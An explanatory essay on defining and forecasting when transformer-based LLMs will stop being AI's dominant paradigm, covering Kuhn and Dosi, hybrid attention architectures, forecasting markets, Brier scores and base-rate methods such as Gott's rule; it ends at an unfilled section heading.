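# Forecasting when a dominant AI paradigm will be superseded, and the record of expert predictions

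## What an AI paradigm is and what it means for one to end

Artificial intelligence (AI) research has had a succession of leading methods since the 1950s. For a couple of decades researchers mostly wrote rules by hand. Later they turned to statistical methods that find patterns in data, and after 2012 to large neural networks. The leading method in December 2026 is the large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM is a large neural network that developers train first to predict text, and it nearly always uses a design called the transformer. Some prominent researchers doubt that LLMs will remain the leading method. The news site Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) describes a handful who have left leading AI companies to build something else.

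A probability that the present approach to AI will have been superseded by 31 December 2030 is meaningless unless the forecaster defines "the present approach" and says what would count as its end.

### Kuhn's paradigms and Dosi's

The word "paradigm" in this sense comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn and his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn* distinguishes two ways he used it. In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything a scientific community shares, including its theories, instruments, values and methods. In the narrow sense, it is an exemplar, an admired piece of work that later researchers copy and use as a standard for their own. Most of the time, scientists solve puzzles within the paradigm without testing it. Results that don't fit accumulate, and if enough of them are troublesome, the community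 loses confidence in the paradigm, which Kuhn called a crisis. A revolution follows only if a rival replaces the old paradigm. The rival need not do everything its predecessor did, and philosophers call what is lost "Kuhn-loss".

Much of this fits AI. In *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, Dhar (2023) applies Kuhn's ideas and attributes each change to a bottleneck. Expert systems, which are programs of hand-written if-then rules, stalled because getting the rules from human specialists could take years. The machine-learning methods that followed needed people to turn raw data into suitable features first. The move to neural networks also brought Kuhn-loss, because an expert system keeps each piece of knowledge in one place where a person can read it, whereas a neural network spreads it across its connections.

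Kuhn's most disputed claim, that rival paradigms share no common measure, applies less well to AI, where researchers often do have one. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, which tested programs on labelling photographs, a neural network now known as AlexNet reached 85 percent accuracy (counting an answer as right if the correct label was among five guesses). Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* puts that ten percentage points above the 2011 winner, which used a different method. Researchers could compare the two scores whichever method they favoured. Kuhn's claim still partly holds where people disagree about what an AI system should do. A critic may want a system that represents the world as people do, while an admirer of LLMs points to the tasks they complete.

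Kuhn was also writing about physics, chemistry, biology and neighbouring sciences, according to a Routledge introduction to his book. AI is at least half engineering, and for engineering the better guide is Giovanni Dosi's 1982 paper *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, which applied Kuhn's idea to the economics of technical change. Martinelli, in *An emerging paradigm or just another trajectory*, quotes Dosi's definition of a technological paradigm as a model and a "'pattern' of solution of selected technological problems", based on selected scientific principles and materials. Cimoli and Dosi (1995), in *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development*, add that engineers in a field share know-how, much of it unwritten, along with ideas about how to improve things and a basic model of the product. They refine that model for years, and this refinement is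 called a trajectory. Aeroplanes, for example, can get faster and heavier for a long time without a change of paradigm.

In the industry Martinelli studied, telephone switches, a forecaster who announced a new paradigm with each new generation of switch would have been wrong most of the time. The industry went through seven generations. Martinelli collected 6,214 patents from 1924 to 2003, traced the main line of citations through them, and read the patents on that line to see which problems the inventors were attacking and what rules of thumb they used. Inventors used the same rules of thumb across different generations, and a new paradigm emerged only in the mid-1990s.

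According to the STEPS Centre's summary of *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, Dosi acknowledged that the similarity between science and technology might be tenuous, and he offered no mathematical model for predicting a particular paradigm. His theory helps define what would count as a change of paradigm, but it doesn't predict when one will happen.

An AI paradigm is the shared method, tools and standards of success that most work in the field builds on at a given time. The incumbent is the dominant method at the time of a forecast, and a challenger is a method that might replace it. Supersession occurs when another method replaces the incumbent as the dominant one, by a stated measure.

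Under that definition, a paradigm can stall or fall out of fashion without being superseded. Support vector machines, a statistical technique for sorting examples into categories, won the ImageNet competition in 2010 and again in 2011 with barely any improvement, but they were still the dominant method. A method that falls out of fashion may also remain in use. Understanding AI reports that banks began using Yann LeCun's neural networks to process cheques in the mid-1990s, and that the networks at one point handled more than a tenth of all cheques deposited in the United States. Meanwhile, researchers were drifting away from neural networks.

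### What a transformer does

An LLM turns each token (a word or fragment of a word) into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The transformer, a design from 2017, is distinguished by its attention layers. For each token, an attention layer computes how relevant the other tokens in view are and mixes in information from them accordingly. Dhar gives the example of a chicken that didn't cross the road "because it was wet" or "because it was tired". "It" means the road in the first version and the chicken in the second, and attention lets the numbers for "it" reflect the right noun. Attention compares tokens in pairs, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

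The stack outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the whole computation again.

Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine the strength of its connections. Developers first run the model on a very large amount of text and repeatedly adjust the parameters so that the model assigns a higher probability to the actual next token. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole answers, people or programs score them, and further adjustments make high-scoring answers more likely.

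### Three levels at which something can be replaced

"The present approach" might mean the transformer architecture, or training by text prediction followed by reinforcement learning. It might also mean the broader method of deep learning, in which many-layered neural networks get their parameters from training instead of from a programmer.

Text diffusion changes one of these while leaving the others in place. The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* describes a commercial model that refines several blocks of text at once, whereas a conventional LLM works through the text word by word. Developers train diffusion models to repair damaged text, so the training approach changes along with the way the model produces output. The Decoder discusses this under a heading about what comes after the transformer. But NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B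 A4B IT* (2026), the page for another diffusion model, lists the architecture type as "Transformer" and the base as an existing Gemma 4 model. A reader who relied on the heading would have wrongly recorded that the transformer had been replaced.

A transformer is a deep neural network, so anything that displaces deep learning also displaces the transformer, but the transformer could be displaced without ending deep learning. If both are judged by the same measure of dominance, the probability that deep learning is displaced by 2030 therefore cannot exceed the probability that the transformer is. Forecasts of 15% for deep learning and 10% for the transformer would be inconsistent. Text prediction requires neither. *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of large models, starts its history of language modelling with n-gram models, which estimate the next word by counting short runs of words and don't use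 a neural network.

### The methods that have led AI

In *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, Hao (2019) assigns a leading technique to each decade, while Dhar gives a coarser sequence. The table combines the two accounts and adds the most recent change. All dates are approximate.

| Period | Leading method | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s and 1960s | Game-playing search (Dhar) or early neural networks (Hao) | Search programs explored possible moves; simple networks adjusted their connections with experience |
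| 1970s | Symbolic approaches | Programs manipulated symbols by hand-written rules |
| 1980s | Expert systems | Programs applied if-then rules drawn from human specialists |
| 1990s | Bayesian networks | Graphs of probabilities linked causes to evidence |
| 2000s | Support vector machines | An algorithm found the best boundary between categories of examples |
| 2012 to about 2018 | Deep neural networks | Training on large datasets replaced hand-made features |
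| About 2018 to the present | Transformers pre-trained on text | A single model, trained to predict text, serves many tasks |

The early rows are the weakest. Hao counted words in the abstracts of papers, up to November 2018, from an online archive whose AI section begins in 1993, so everything before the 1990s is summarized rather than measured. She and Dhar also disagree about the 1960s. Her data for the 1990s and 2000s show several methods in steady competition, so "leading" overstates the position of any one of them.

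The problem of levels appears again in the last row. Dhar counts the arrival of large pre-trained models as a new paradigm. Someone counting at the level of deep learning would see no change since 2012, while someone counting architectures in language modelling would see one, when transformers replaced the recurrent networks that processed text step by step. How often AI changes paradigm therefore depends heavily on the level chosen, as does any base rate a forecaster takes from the list.

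A newly dominant method can also be an old invention. AlexNet was a convolutional network, a type LeCun had developed about twenty years earlier, and Understanding AI finds few design differences between the two. AlexNet differed mainly in size, with 60 million parameters against 60,000 in a network LeCun described in 1998. In the years between, researchers had gained the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs and graphics chips fast enough to train on it.

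### What is dominant in December 2026

The dominant paradigm today is the transformer-based large language model (LLM). *Transformer* slightly overstates how long transformers have dominated AI ("for a decade"), since the design dates from 2017, but its claim that every LLM runs on deep learning is hard to dispute. The evidence about particular models varies considerably and is best when the developer publishes the weights (the values of the model's parameters).

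Google's *Gemma 4 31B* model card, for instance, describes one model in the open-weight Gemma 4 family as a single decoder-only transformer, a type that generates text by continuing it. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* reviews the changes Google made to the attention layers to handle long texts and concludes that "the basic transformer block remains recognizable". In Dosi's terms, these changes are movement along a trajectory, as is the now common mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a fraction of a model's parameters for each token. ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, an open model from November 2026, uses 14 billion of its 280 billion parameters at a time, according to the fact sheets in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*.

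Other entries in the gallery are harder to classify. The 64-layer design of Qwen3.8-27B has only 16 attention layers. The other 48 are DeltaNet layers, which carry forward a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing every pair of tokens. People disagree about whether such a hybrid is still a transformer. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* shows that large developers make different choices. It describes Meta's Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model added in October 2026, as combining local and global attention, while Kimi K3 uses its own delta layer.

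Outsiders know less about the closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* states that both rest on transformers. That is very probably right, but it is a reporter's description in an article about a rival design, not a specification from either company. Google's Gemini 2.5 models of 2025 were mixture-of-experts models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a card for the newer Gemini 4 Argon, updated on 13 October 2026, and anyone settling the 2030 question would have to start with documents like this. A company could move its flagship to a hybrid design, and outsiders might not find out for some time.

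### Probabilities and how to score them

Nobody can ever prove the claim "Transformers will be replaced" wrong, because it has no date. A probability with a deadline is better, but judging it takes some care. If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, that does not make the forecast bad, because one in five such events should happen. Readers can check a forecaster's calibration over many forecasts by comparing the stated probabilities with how often the events occur.

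The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, grades each forecast. It is the squared gap between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1. For example, a forecaster might give a 20% probability that the present approach will have been superseded by 31 December 2030. If it hasn't been superseded by then, the score is (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. If it has, the score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. A forecaster who says 50% gets 0.25 either way.

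If the event happens in two of ten questions like this one, a forecaster who said 20% each time averages (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. Another who said 5% each time did better on eight of the ten but still averages 0.1825, because each of the two misses scored 0.9025. In general, if the true chance of an event is *q*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Forecasters can therefore expect their best score when they report what they believe. The 2030 question will give each forecaster only one score, which is far too little to tell skill from luck.

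## Writing a question that can be settled

### Level, measure, threshold, date, judge

The 2030 question can't be settled until several decisions are written down as its resolution criteria, the rules for judging whether a forecast came true.

The first decision is whether the question is about an architecture, such as the transformer, or a broader category, such as LLMs, because the other decisions depend on it. Checking whether the transformer has been replaced means examining the types of layers inside models, while checking whether LLMs have been replaced means examining whole products and working out which part does the reasoning.

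The question also needs a measure of dominance. Benchmark results are public and available quickly, and they can show a change in the year it happens, as ImageNet did in 2012. But the method that scores best may not be the one most people use. Anyone can count papers, as Hao did, but researchers often write about whatever is unsolved or fashionable, and companies don't publish some of their best work. Deployed use is closest to what most people mean by "dominant", but it is the hardest to measure because outsiders can't see how much of the world's AI traffic runs on each design.

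Naming several measures helps only if the question also has a rule for when they disagree. On Manifold, people bet play money on questions, and the price of a "yes" share serves as a probability. Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* lists benchmark performance, use in products and research, and adoption by major AI companies. If a new design led the benchmarks while transformers still ran most products, traders would have to guess which measure mattered more.

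The choice of threshold alone can decide whether a forecast counts as correct. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own predictions, marked as correct its forecast that a Chinese lab would overtake the American leaders on "a major leaderboard". Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had come first in July on the web-development board run by Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. The report noted that this was a lead on one task, not overall. If the forecast had said "most major leaderboards", the same result would have counted as a miss.

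"By 31 December 2030" could mean at any time up to that day or on that day. The two readings would give different answers if a challenger led for six months in 2028 and then fell behind again.

Finally, the question needs someone to decide the result and a default for unclear cases. One Manifold author promised to resolve close calls in favour of the transformer, reasoning that a close call means nothing has clearly surpassed it. That rule is reasonable, but it means forecasters should give the transformer a higher probability than they would based on the technology alone.

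### The Frankle–Rush wager

The best-known bet on this subject, between the AI researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, leaves several of these decisions open. Their proposition, as copied in Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, is that on 1 January 2027 a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks. Frankle bet that it will, and Rush bet that it won't.

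Rush explained his reasons for the bet in the CS224U podcast's *Podcast episode: Sasha Rush* (2022). He was interested in S4, a state-space model that keeps a running summary of the text much as DeltaNet layers do, and he wanted to back the idea that a researcher in a lab with a small budget could invent something radically new. When the interviewer suggested he was going to win, Rush replied, "I think I'm going to lose this bet." He argued that companies that train very large models have to plan years ahead, so they avoid major changes even when a better design may exist. Chip makers then build hardware to suit the transformer, which makes alternatives even harder to explore. By this argument, the transformer could stay dominant without being the best possible design. Rush called the wager as much a bet on the sociology of science as on language processing.

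In the same conversation, Rush described the bet as about whether transformers would be "dominating the field", which is a different measure from leading most benchmarks. When the interviewer asked about diffusion models, Rush wasn't sure whether one built mostly from transformer blocks would count, and said he would have to talk to Frankle. The abstract of his later MLSys talk, *Do we need Attention?*, calls the bet "an off-hand wager", and it would be unfair to expect two colleagues to word it as precisely as a contract, but other people have been forecasting the result ever since.

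In December 2026 the wager has a few weeks left and Frankle is well ahead. Before Kimi K3 came out, Raschka judged in *Beyond Standard LLMs* that LLMs based on the classic transformer were still the state of the art for text and code. Kimi K3 is a hybrid like Qwen3.8-27B, but even if Rush and Frankle agreed that hybrids are not "Transformer-like", its first place on a single web-development leaderboard falls far short of leading most language benchmarks. Rush can now win only if several leading closed models turn out to be hybrids and Frankle accepts a strict definition of "Transformer-like", which seems unlikely.

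### Why one site said 98% and another 64%

Metaculus is a site that combines probabilities entered by forecasters. Its version of the wager, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art* (2024), stood at 98% in October 2025. The same proposition stood at only 64% on Manifold in April 2026, even though less time remained for transformers to be overtaken.

The gap already existed in 2025, so the six months between the two figures don't explain it. Manifold had the wager at 56% in August 2025, and a Metaculus reading from the same year was 90%.

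The small crowd on Metaculus is a reason to distrust its 98% more than Manifold's 64%. The Metaculus question had 19 forecasters, whereas Manifold's page listed 129 traders. The Metaculus figure had also moved a long way with few new forecasters. In October 2024, when the question, written by the users will_aldred and elifland, had 13 forecasters, it stood at 72%. But the high number was not a quirk of those 19 people, since a similar Metaculus question, *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020), was at 94% with 66 forecasters in November 2025.

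Play money is a more plausible explanation for the gap, but it may not be enough, since Metaculus forecasters don't stake real money either. Someone who trusted Metaculus could have bought "yes" on Manifold at 64 and expected to collect 100 eight months later, a gain of 56%. Nobody did so on a scale that closed the gap, perhaps because the winnings were worth nothing. Yet in December 2025, Manifold traders, also using play money, put *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* at 97%. The comparison is imperfect because that market was within weeks of its deadline, but it shows that play money can produce a confident price.

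The 97% market also had much clearer rules. Its creator would resolve it "yes" if the best language model was still recognizably a modified transformer. A "no" required a design at least as different from transformers as transformers are from the recurrent networks before them. On the wager's Manifold page, by contrast, one trader complained that the linked site gave no details. Another asked about Jamba, an early hybrid. The reply was that transformers combined with supporting parts, such as document retrieval, would count, but that doesn't settle the case of a model whose layers are mostly of another kind.

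A trader who is certain that models with some attention in them will lead on 1 January 2027 might still see a one-in-three chance that they will be hybrids and that the judge will reject hybrids. That trader should pay about 67, close to Manifold's price, despite having no doubts about the technology. Prices on the 2028 market fit this reading. Its author ruled that hybrids with transformer components do not count as a loss of dominance, and in April 2026 Manifold put the chance of a loss at 15%. That leaves 85% for the transformer, over a period a year longer than the wager's. However, only six people had traded on the 2028 market, and it covers images and other domains as well as language.

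There is weak evidence that the wording does not explain everything. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* defined "transformer-like" at length, down to the required components, and its price in September 2025 was still 63%. The evidence is weak because the market had ten traders, a later deadline and a creator who promised to decide by "my sole judgement".

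Vague wording is the most likely main cause of the gap, and low stakes probably let it persist. Averaging the two prices gives 81%, which is not a forecast of either the technology or how two friends will interpret a phrase. It makes more sense to use the higher price as the probability that attention will still be in the leading models, and to estimate the odds of a strict reading separately.

### Is a hybrid a transformer?

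*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, described it as a model "based entirely on attention". Read literally, that phrase excludes every hybrid, but hardly anyone is that strict, and question writers treat hybrids differently. The 2028 market counts a hybrid as a transformer. Under Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture*, a "significant fusion" of a transformer with other components can qualify as a new architecture if it is also significantly better than earlier LLMs. The same hybrid could therefore resolve the two markets differently.

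Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* proposed a middle course. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system about as capable as a person across most tasks.) It counts a model as a transformer if attention does more than half of the mixing between tokens, which lets one part of the text influence another. It measures this share by the number of parameters in the relevant layers. "Linear attention" counts as attention, but recurrence and state-space layers such as Mamba do not.

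Whether linear attention deserves its name is the crux. In ordinary attention, also called softmax attention, the model gives each token a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*, all lists of numbers. To process token *t*, it compares *q*ₜ with the key of every token so far and takes a weighted average of their values, so it has to keep all those keys and values in memory. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, the step that turns the comparisons into weights adding up to one. Without it, the sum can be rearranged so that the model keeps only one table of numbers, *S*, and updates it at each token:

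*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ,  output = *S*ₜ*q*ₜ

The table stays the same size however long the text becomes. This is a recurrence, the very thing the 2017 design got rid of. In Mamba-2, a state-space layer, the core update has almost the same form, except that the old table fades a little at each step:

*S*ₜ = *a*ₜ*S*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ, with *a*ₜ between 0 and 1

Like Mamba-2, the linear attention in recent hybrid models gradually reduces the weight of older entries in its memory table. It also corrects outdated entries. A rule that accepts linear attention but rejects Mamba-2 therefore distinguishes the two layers more by their origins than by what they compute.

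Three open-weight models show how much depends on this. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 93 layers, 69 of which use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* identifies the other 24 as Gated MLA, a form of softmax attention that compresses the stored keys and values. These are every fourth layer and the final one. Qwen3.8-27B has roughly the same ratio of linear to softmax layers, using DeltaNet for its linear attention. The earlier Qwen3.5 did too, with three linear layers before each softmax layer, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026).

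*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano has 52 layers, made up of 23 Mamba-2 layers, 23 mixture-of-experts layers and 6 attention layers. The mixture-of-experts layers process each token separately, so attention makes up 6 of the 29 layers that mix tokens. Dividing 6 by 52 would understate attention's share by nearly half.

| Model | Layers that mix tokens | Softmax attention layers | Attention's share if linear attention counts | Attention's share if it doesn't |
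|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 24 | 100% | 26% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64 | 16 | 100% | 25% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 29 | 6 | 21% | 21% |

Whether Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B are transformers depends on whether linear attention counts as attention. Nemotron 3 Nano isn't a transformer under either definition, and NVIDIA also uses its design in larger models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes the whole family as having only "a select few" attention layers, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports extending the design to 550 billion parameters.

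The table counts layers, whereas the Manifold author's rule counts parameters. The verdict in the last column would change only if each softmax layer had nearly three times as many mixing parameters as each linear layer in Kimi K3, or nearly four times as many as each Mamba-2 layer in Nemotron 3 Nano. Parameter counts can also mislead. Zamba2, an older hybrid, reuses shared attention modules at several points in the network, so counting their parameters once would understate attention's importance when the model runs.

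A researcher could instead remove each kind of layer and measure how much worse the model gets. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports this test on a hybrid with three linear layers to each attention layer. It used perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token. Removing the linear layers multiplied perplexity by more than 35,000, and removing the attention layers multiplied it by about 82. This suggests that the linear layers contribute more to the model's predictions, but the test removed three times as many of them, and removing either kind severely damages the model. Attention also copies exact details from far back in the text, which the fixed-size table does poorly. Counting layers is cruder, but anyone with the published configuration can do it and get the same answer.

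Most hybrids are not currently near the 50% line. *What Broke &amp; Why* notes that three teams independently arrived at a ratio of three to one. It also describes an experiment in which an equal split did almost exactly as well, so a developer could move a model to the line for its own reasons. A question writer should specify how the question resolves at exactly 50%.

### Brooks's "next big thing"

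The problem of levels can also affect a forecast with clear dates. In 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. Giving both limits was better practice than most, because the forecast could be wrong in either direction. In January 2022 he added that he would deserve a bad grade if only derivatives of deep learning had turned up. He later counted LLMs as the next big thing and his prediction as a success.

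There is a case for counting LLMs as the new paradigm Brooks forecast. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and LLMs took over public discussion of AI and much of the industry's spending in 2023, at the start of Brooks's forecast window. Dhar's history also treats them as a new paradigm. The transformer already existed when Brooks wrote, but that doesn't rule LLMs out, because a technology can emerge after it has been invented. AlexNet was also an old kind of network.

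The case against him is stronger. An LLM is a deep neural network, so it isn't beyond deep learning in the ordinary sense. It also fits the description "a derivative of deep learning" very well, and Brooks himself had set that standard less than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The event may also have come before his window opened, because transformers trained on text were already the leading method for language among researchers by about 2018. To place the event in 2023, Brooks has to date it from when the public got access, and to place it beyond deep learning, he has to compare products rather than the methods underneath. Both choices can be defended, but he didn't specify either one in 2018.

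On the plain reading, the forecast is unresolved because nothing beyond deep learning has yet become the generally accepted next big thing, and about a year at most remains before the deadline. Brooks gave dates but no probability. If we assume he was 80% confident, his Brier score would be 0.04 if LLMs count as a success and 0.64 if the forecast fails at the deadline. Brooks could have prevented the dispute by stating in 2018 whether a new kind of deep network would qualify, or by having someone else judge the outcome.

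### Two versions of the 2030 question

The running question needs two versions, one for the transformer and one for LLMs.

> Version A: On 31 December 2030, the leading general-purpose models are no longer mainly attention-based.

The "leading models" are the highest-ranked model from each of the top five developers on Arena's overall text ranking that day, and at least three of the five must meet the condition. If Arena has closed, the Artificial Analysis model index replaces it. A model is "mainly attention-based" if at least half of the layers that mix tokens use softmax attention, including local attention, which covers only nearby tokens, but not linear attention. If a developer hasn't disclosed the design, the model counts as attention-based unless the developer has confirmed that most of its mixing layers use something other than softmax attention. Someone with no stake in the outcome,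 named in advance, settles disputes.

Choosing to exclude linear attention makes version A easier to fulfil. If the top developers all adopted Kimi K3's proportions and disclosed them, A would come true, though many engineers would still call the models transformers. The exclusion classifies models by what they compute rather than by what they are called. A forecaster who prefers to count linear attention should state that and give a lower probability.

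The default for secret designs, by contrast, lowers the probability of version A. If a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that enough of the leading models will have switched, and a 60% chance that their developers will disclose it if they have, the probability of version A is 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%. These inputs are illustrative, but a forecast about published facts can be well below a forecast about the technology.

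> Version B: On 31 December 2030, an LLM is no longer the central component of the leading general-purpose AI systems.

The phrase "central component" comes from a forecast by Yann LeCun. Here it means the part that does most of the system's reasoning and planning, a test borrowed from the AGI market. The five developers, the threshold of three and the judge are the same as in version A, and undisclosed systems count as LLM-based by default. Hybrids and text diffusion models also count as LLMs. Models that learn from text and images together count if predicting text made up most of their first stage of training. Without this last rule, a forecaster could claim that Kimi K3 is not an LLM merely because it also handles images and video.

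Either version can come true without the other. If developers switch to hybrids that still learn mainly by predicting text, only A comes true. If they build their systems around a transformer that learns mostly from video and plans by predicting what will happen next, only B does. A forecaster can therefore give either one the higher probability without contradiction. The transformer and deep learning are different, because superseding deep learning would also mean superseding the transformer.

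## Finding a base rate from how long earlier methods lasted

Leading methods in AI have lost their position several times since the 1950s, so a forecaster can estimate an initial probability for the 2030 question before looking at any particular challenger. The past cases chosen for comparison are the reference class, and the frequency of the event among them is the base rate. The calculations below assume that the end of 2030 is about 4.1 years away.

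### Gott's rule

The physicist J. Richard Gott III proposed a method that needs only the age of the thing in question, in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Suppose someone comes across a thing at a random moment in its life. There is a 50% chance that the moment falls in the first half, in which case the thing will last at least as long again as it already has. More generally, if its age is *t* and its total lifetime is *T*, the fraction *t*/*T* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The thing lasts at least *Y* more years whenever that fraction is no greater than *t*/(*t* + *Y*), so

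P(survives *Y* more years at age *t*) = *t*/(*t* + *Y*)

Gott applied the rule to the human species, which he took to be 200,000 years old, and concluded with 95% confidence that it would last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

The transformer is 9.5 years old, counting from the 2017 paper. Its chance of surviving to the end of 2030 is 9.5/(9.5 + 4.1), or 70%, which leaves a 30% chance that something replaces it. Other starting dates give quite different answers.

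| What the forecaster counts from | Age in years | Chance of replacement by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's win in 2012 (deep learning) | 14.2 | 22% |
| The transformer paper in 2017 | 9.5 | 30% |
| The transformer's dominance, if dated from 2019 or 2020 | 7 | 37% |
| ChatGPT's release in 2022 | 4 | 51% |

The 2030 question is about losing a dominant position, so a method's age should be counted from when it became dominant. That favours 37% over 30% for the transformer, though nobody can say exactly which year it became dominant. The last row is harder to defend because LLMs already led language research before ChatGPT made them famous.

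Gott's rule also has a more basic problem, which Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, explains. In a large sample of things at random points in their lives, about half will be in the first half. That is true, but it describes a sample whose ages nobody has looked at. Once the forecaster knows the age of a particular thing, the prediction depends on how long things of that kind tend to last. The forecaster should rule out every lifetime shorter than the present age and keep the relative odds of the rest. If Π(*t*) is the share of such things that last at least *t* years, then

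P(survives *Y* more years at age *t*) = Π(*t* + *Y*)/Π(*t*)

This equals Gott's answer only if Π(*t*) is proportional to 1/*t*, which means that half of the survivors disappear each time the age doubles. Some things may follow this pattern, but dogs don't. In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs that belonged to people in his department. Gott's rule gives each dog an even chance of reaching twice its age. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it would not live that long, with 2:1 odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined. By 2008 all six had died, and Caves reckoned he would have won every bet.

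Caves recommends the rule only for things with no identifiable time scale, and he thinks most human institutions have one. It isn't clear whether the transformer becomes easier or harder to replace as it ages. If methods wear out as unsolved problems pile up, its risk of being replaced rises with age, like a dog's risk of dying, and Gott's rule overestimates how long it will last. But companies and chip makers have spent years building around the transformer, as Rush pointed out when he explained his bet, and that could make it harder to replace as it gets older. Kierland and Monton (2005), in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, find faults in Gott's argument but defend the idea that in many circumstances a greater age makes a longer future more likely.

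The assumption that we are asking at a random moment is also doubtful. People are asking when the transformer will be replaced because it is famous and because some prominent researchers have started to bet against it. Hardly anyone would have asked in the summer of 2017. At the end of 2018, when the transformer was a year and a half old, the rule would have given it a 73% chance of being replaced within 4.1 years.

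### A constant hazard

A forecaster can instead ignore the transformer's age and count how often leading methods have changed. The simplest model assumes a constant hazard rate *h*, the chance per year that the incumbent falls given that it hasn't fallen yet. Over a short slice of a year, *dt*, the incumbent survives with probability 1 − *h* *dt*. Multiplying the survival probabilities of all the slices in *Y* years gives exp(−*hY*), so

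P(ended within *Y* years) = 1 − exp(−*hY*)

One change a decade means *h* = 0.1, and the chance of a change by the end of 2030 is 1 − exp(−0.41), or about 34%. The chance is lower than 41% because 0.41 is the average number of changes, and some futures would have more than one.

This is close to Gott's 30%, but only because of the transformer's current age, so neither figure is evidence for the other. Gott's rule implies an annual hazard of 1/*t*, where *t* is the method's age in years, which is about one in ten at 9.5 years. The two estimates differed in 2018, and they will diverge again if the transformer lasts.

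If the hazard is constant, a new dominant method is as likely to be superseded next year as one that has led for twenty years. That seems unlikely to be exactly right, but there are too few past cases to show whether the hazard rises or falls with a method's age.

### One technique per decade

The figure of one change a decade comes from the list of leading techniques in Hao's *MIT Technology Review* study of 16,625 paper abstracts. Hao found three trends in the word counts. Among the 100 most common words, "logic", "constraint" and "rule" fell the most, while "data", "network" and "performance" rose the most. Hao read this as a shift from hand-written knowledge to machine learning by the early 2000s. Neural networks then overtook the other learning methods in the early 2010s. In the last few years of the data, more papers mentioned reinforcement learning.

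Hao then listed a technique for each decade. She reported that Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, thought the 2020s should be no different, which would mean the era of deep learning might soon end. Domingos didn't claim to know what would follow. Brooks's forecast of a "next big thing" by 2027 relied on a similar pattern.

It is hard to say how confident the prediction was, because two copies of Hao's article word it differently and neither gives a probability. The subheading of a 2022 copy says the era of deep learning "may come to an end", while a repost says it "is coming to an end".

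Nearly eight years later, deep learning is still dominant. One reason the pattern hasn't continued is that it was weaker than it looked. Dividing history into decades and naming one winner for each produces at most one change per decade, however the methods actually rose and fell. The leading methods of the 1990s and 2000s were also only narrowly ahead, so losing first place then was a much smaller change than deep learning losing its large lead would be.

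The list also mixes individual techniques, such as Bayesian networks and support vector machines, with deep learning, which is a family of techniques. The rate at which individual techniques change is weak evidence of how soon a family will be replaced.

Deep learning has absorbed ideas that might otherwise have displaced it. When knowledge-based systems stalled, researchers turned to a different approach, but when recurrent networks had trouble with long texts, researchers replaced them with another neural network, the transformer. Reinforcement learning, the rising rival in the study's last chart, became a stage in training LLMs.

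Defenders of the pattern can point out that the 2020s have three years left. If the true hazard is one change a decade, deep learning had a 24% chance of lasting the 14.2 years it has so far, and a 45% chance of surviving from the article's publication in January 2019 until now. Its survival is therefore only weak evidence against that rate, although it rules out a regular ten-year cycle. Defenders can also argue that the 2020s already have their own technique, because if support vector machines and Bayesian networks count separately, transformers should count separately from the convolutional networks of the 2010s. I think this argument supports the list but not the forecast, which was about deep learning as a whole.

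### Church's pendulum

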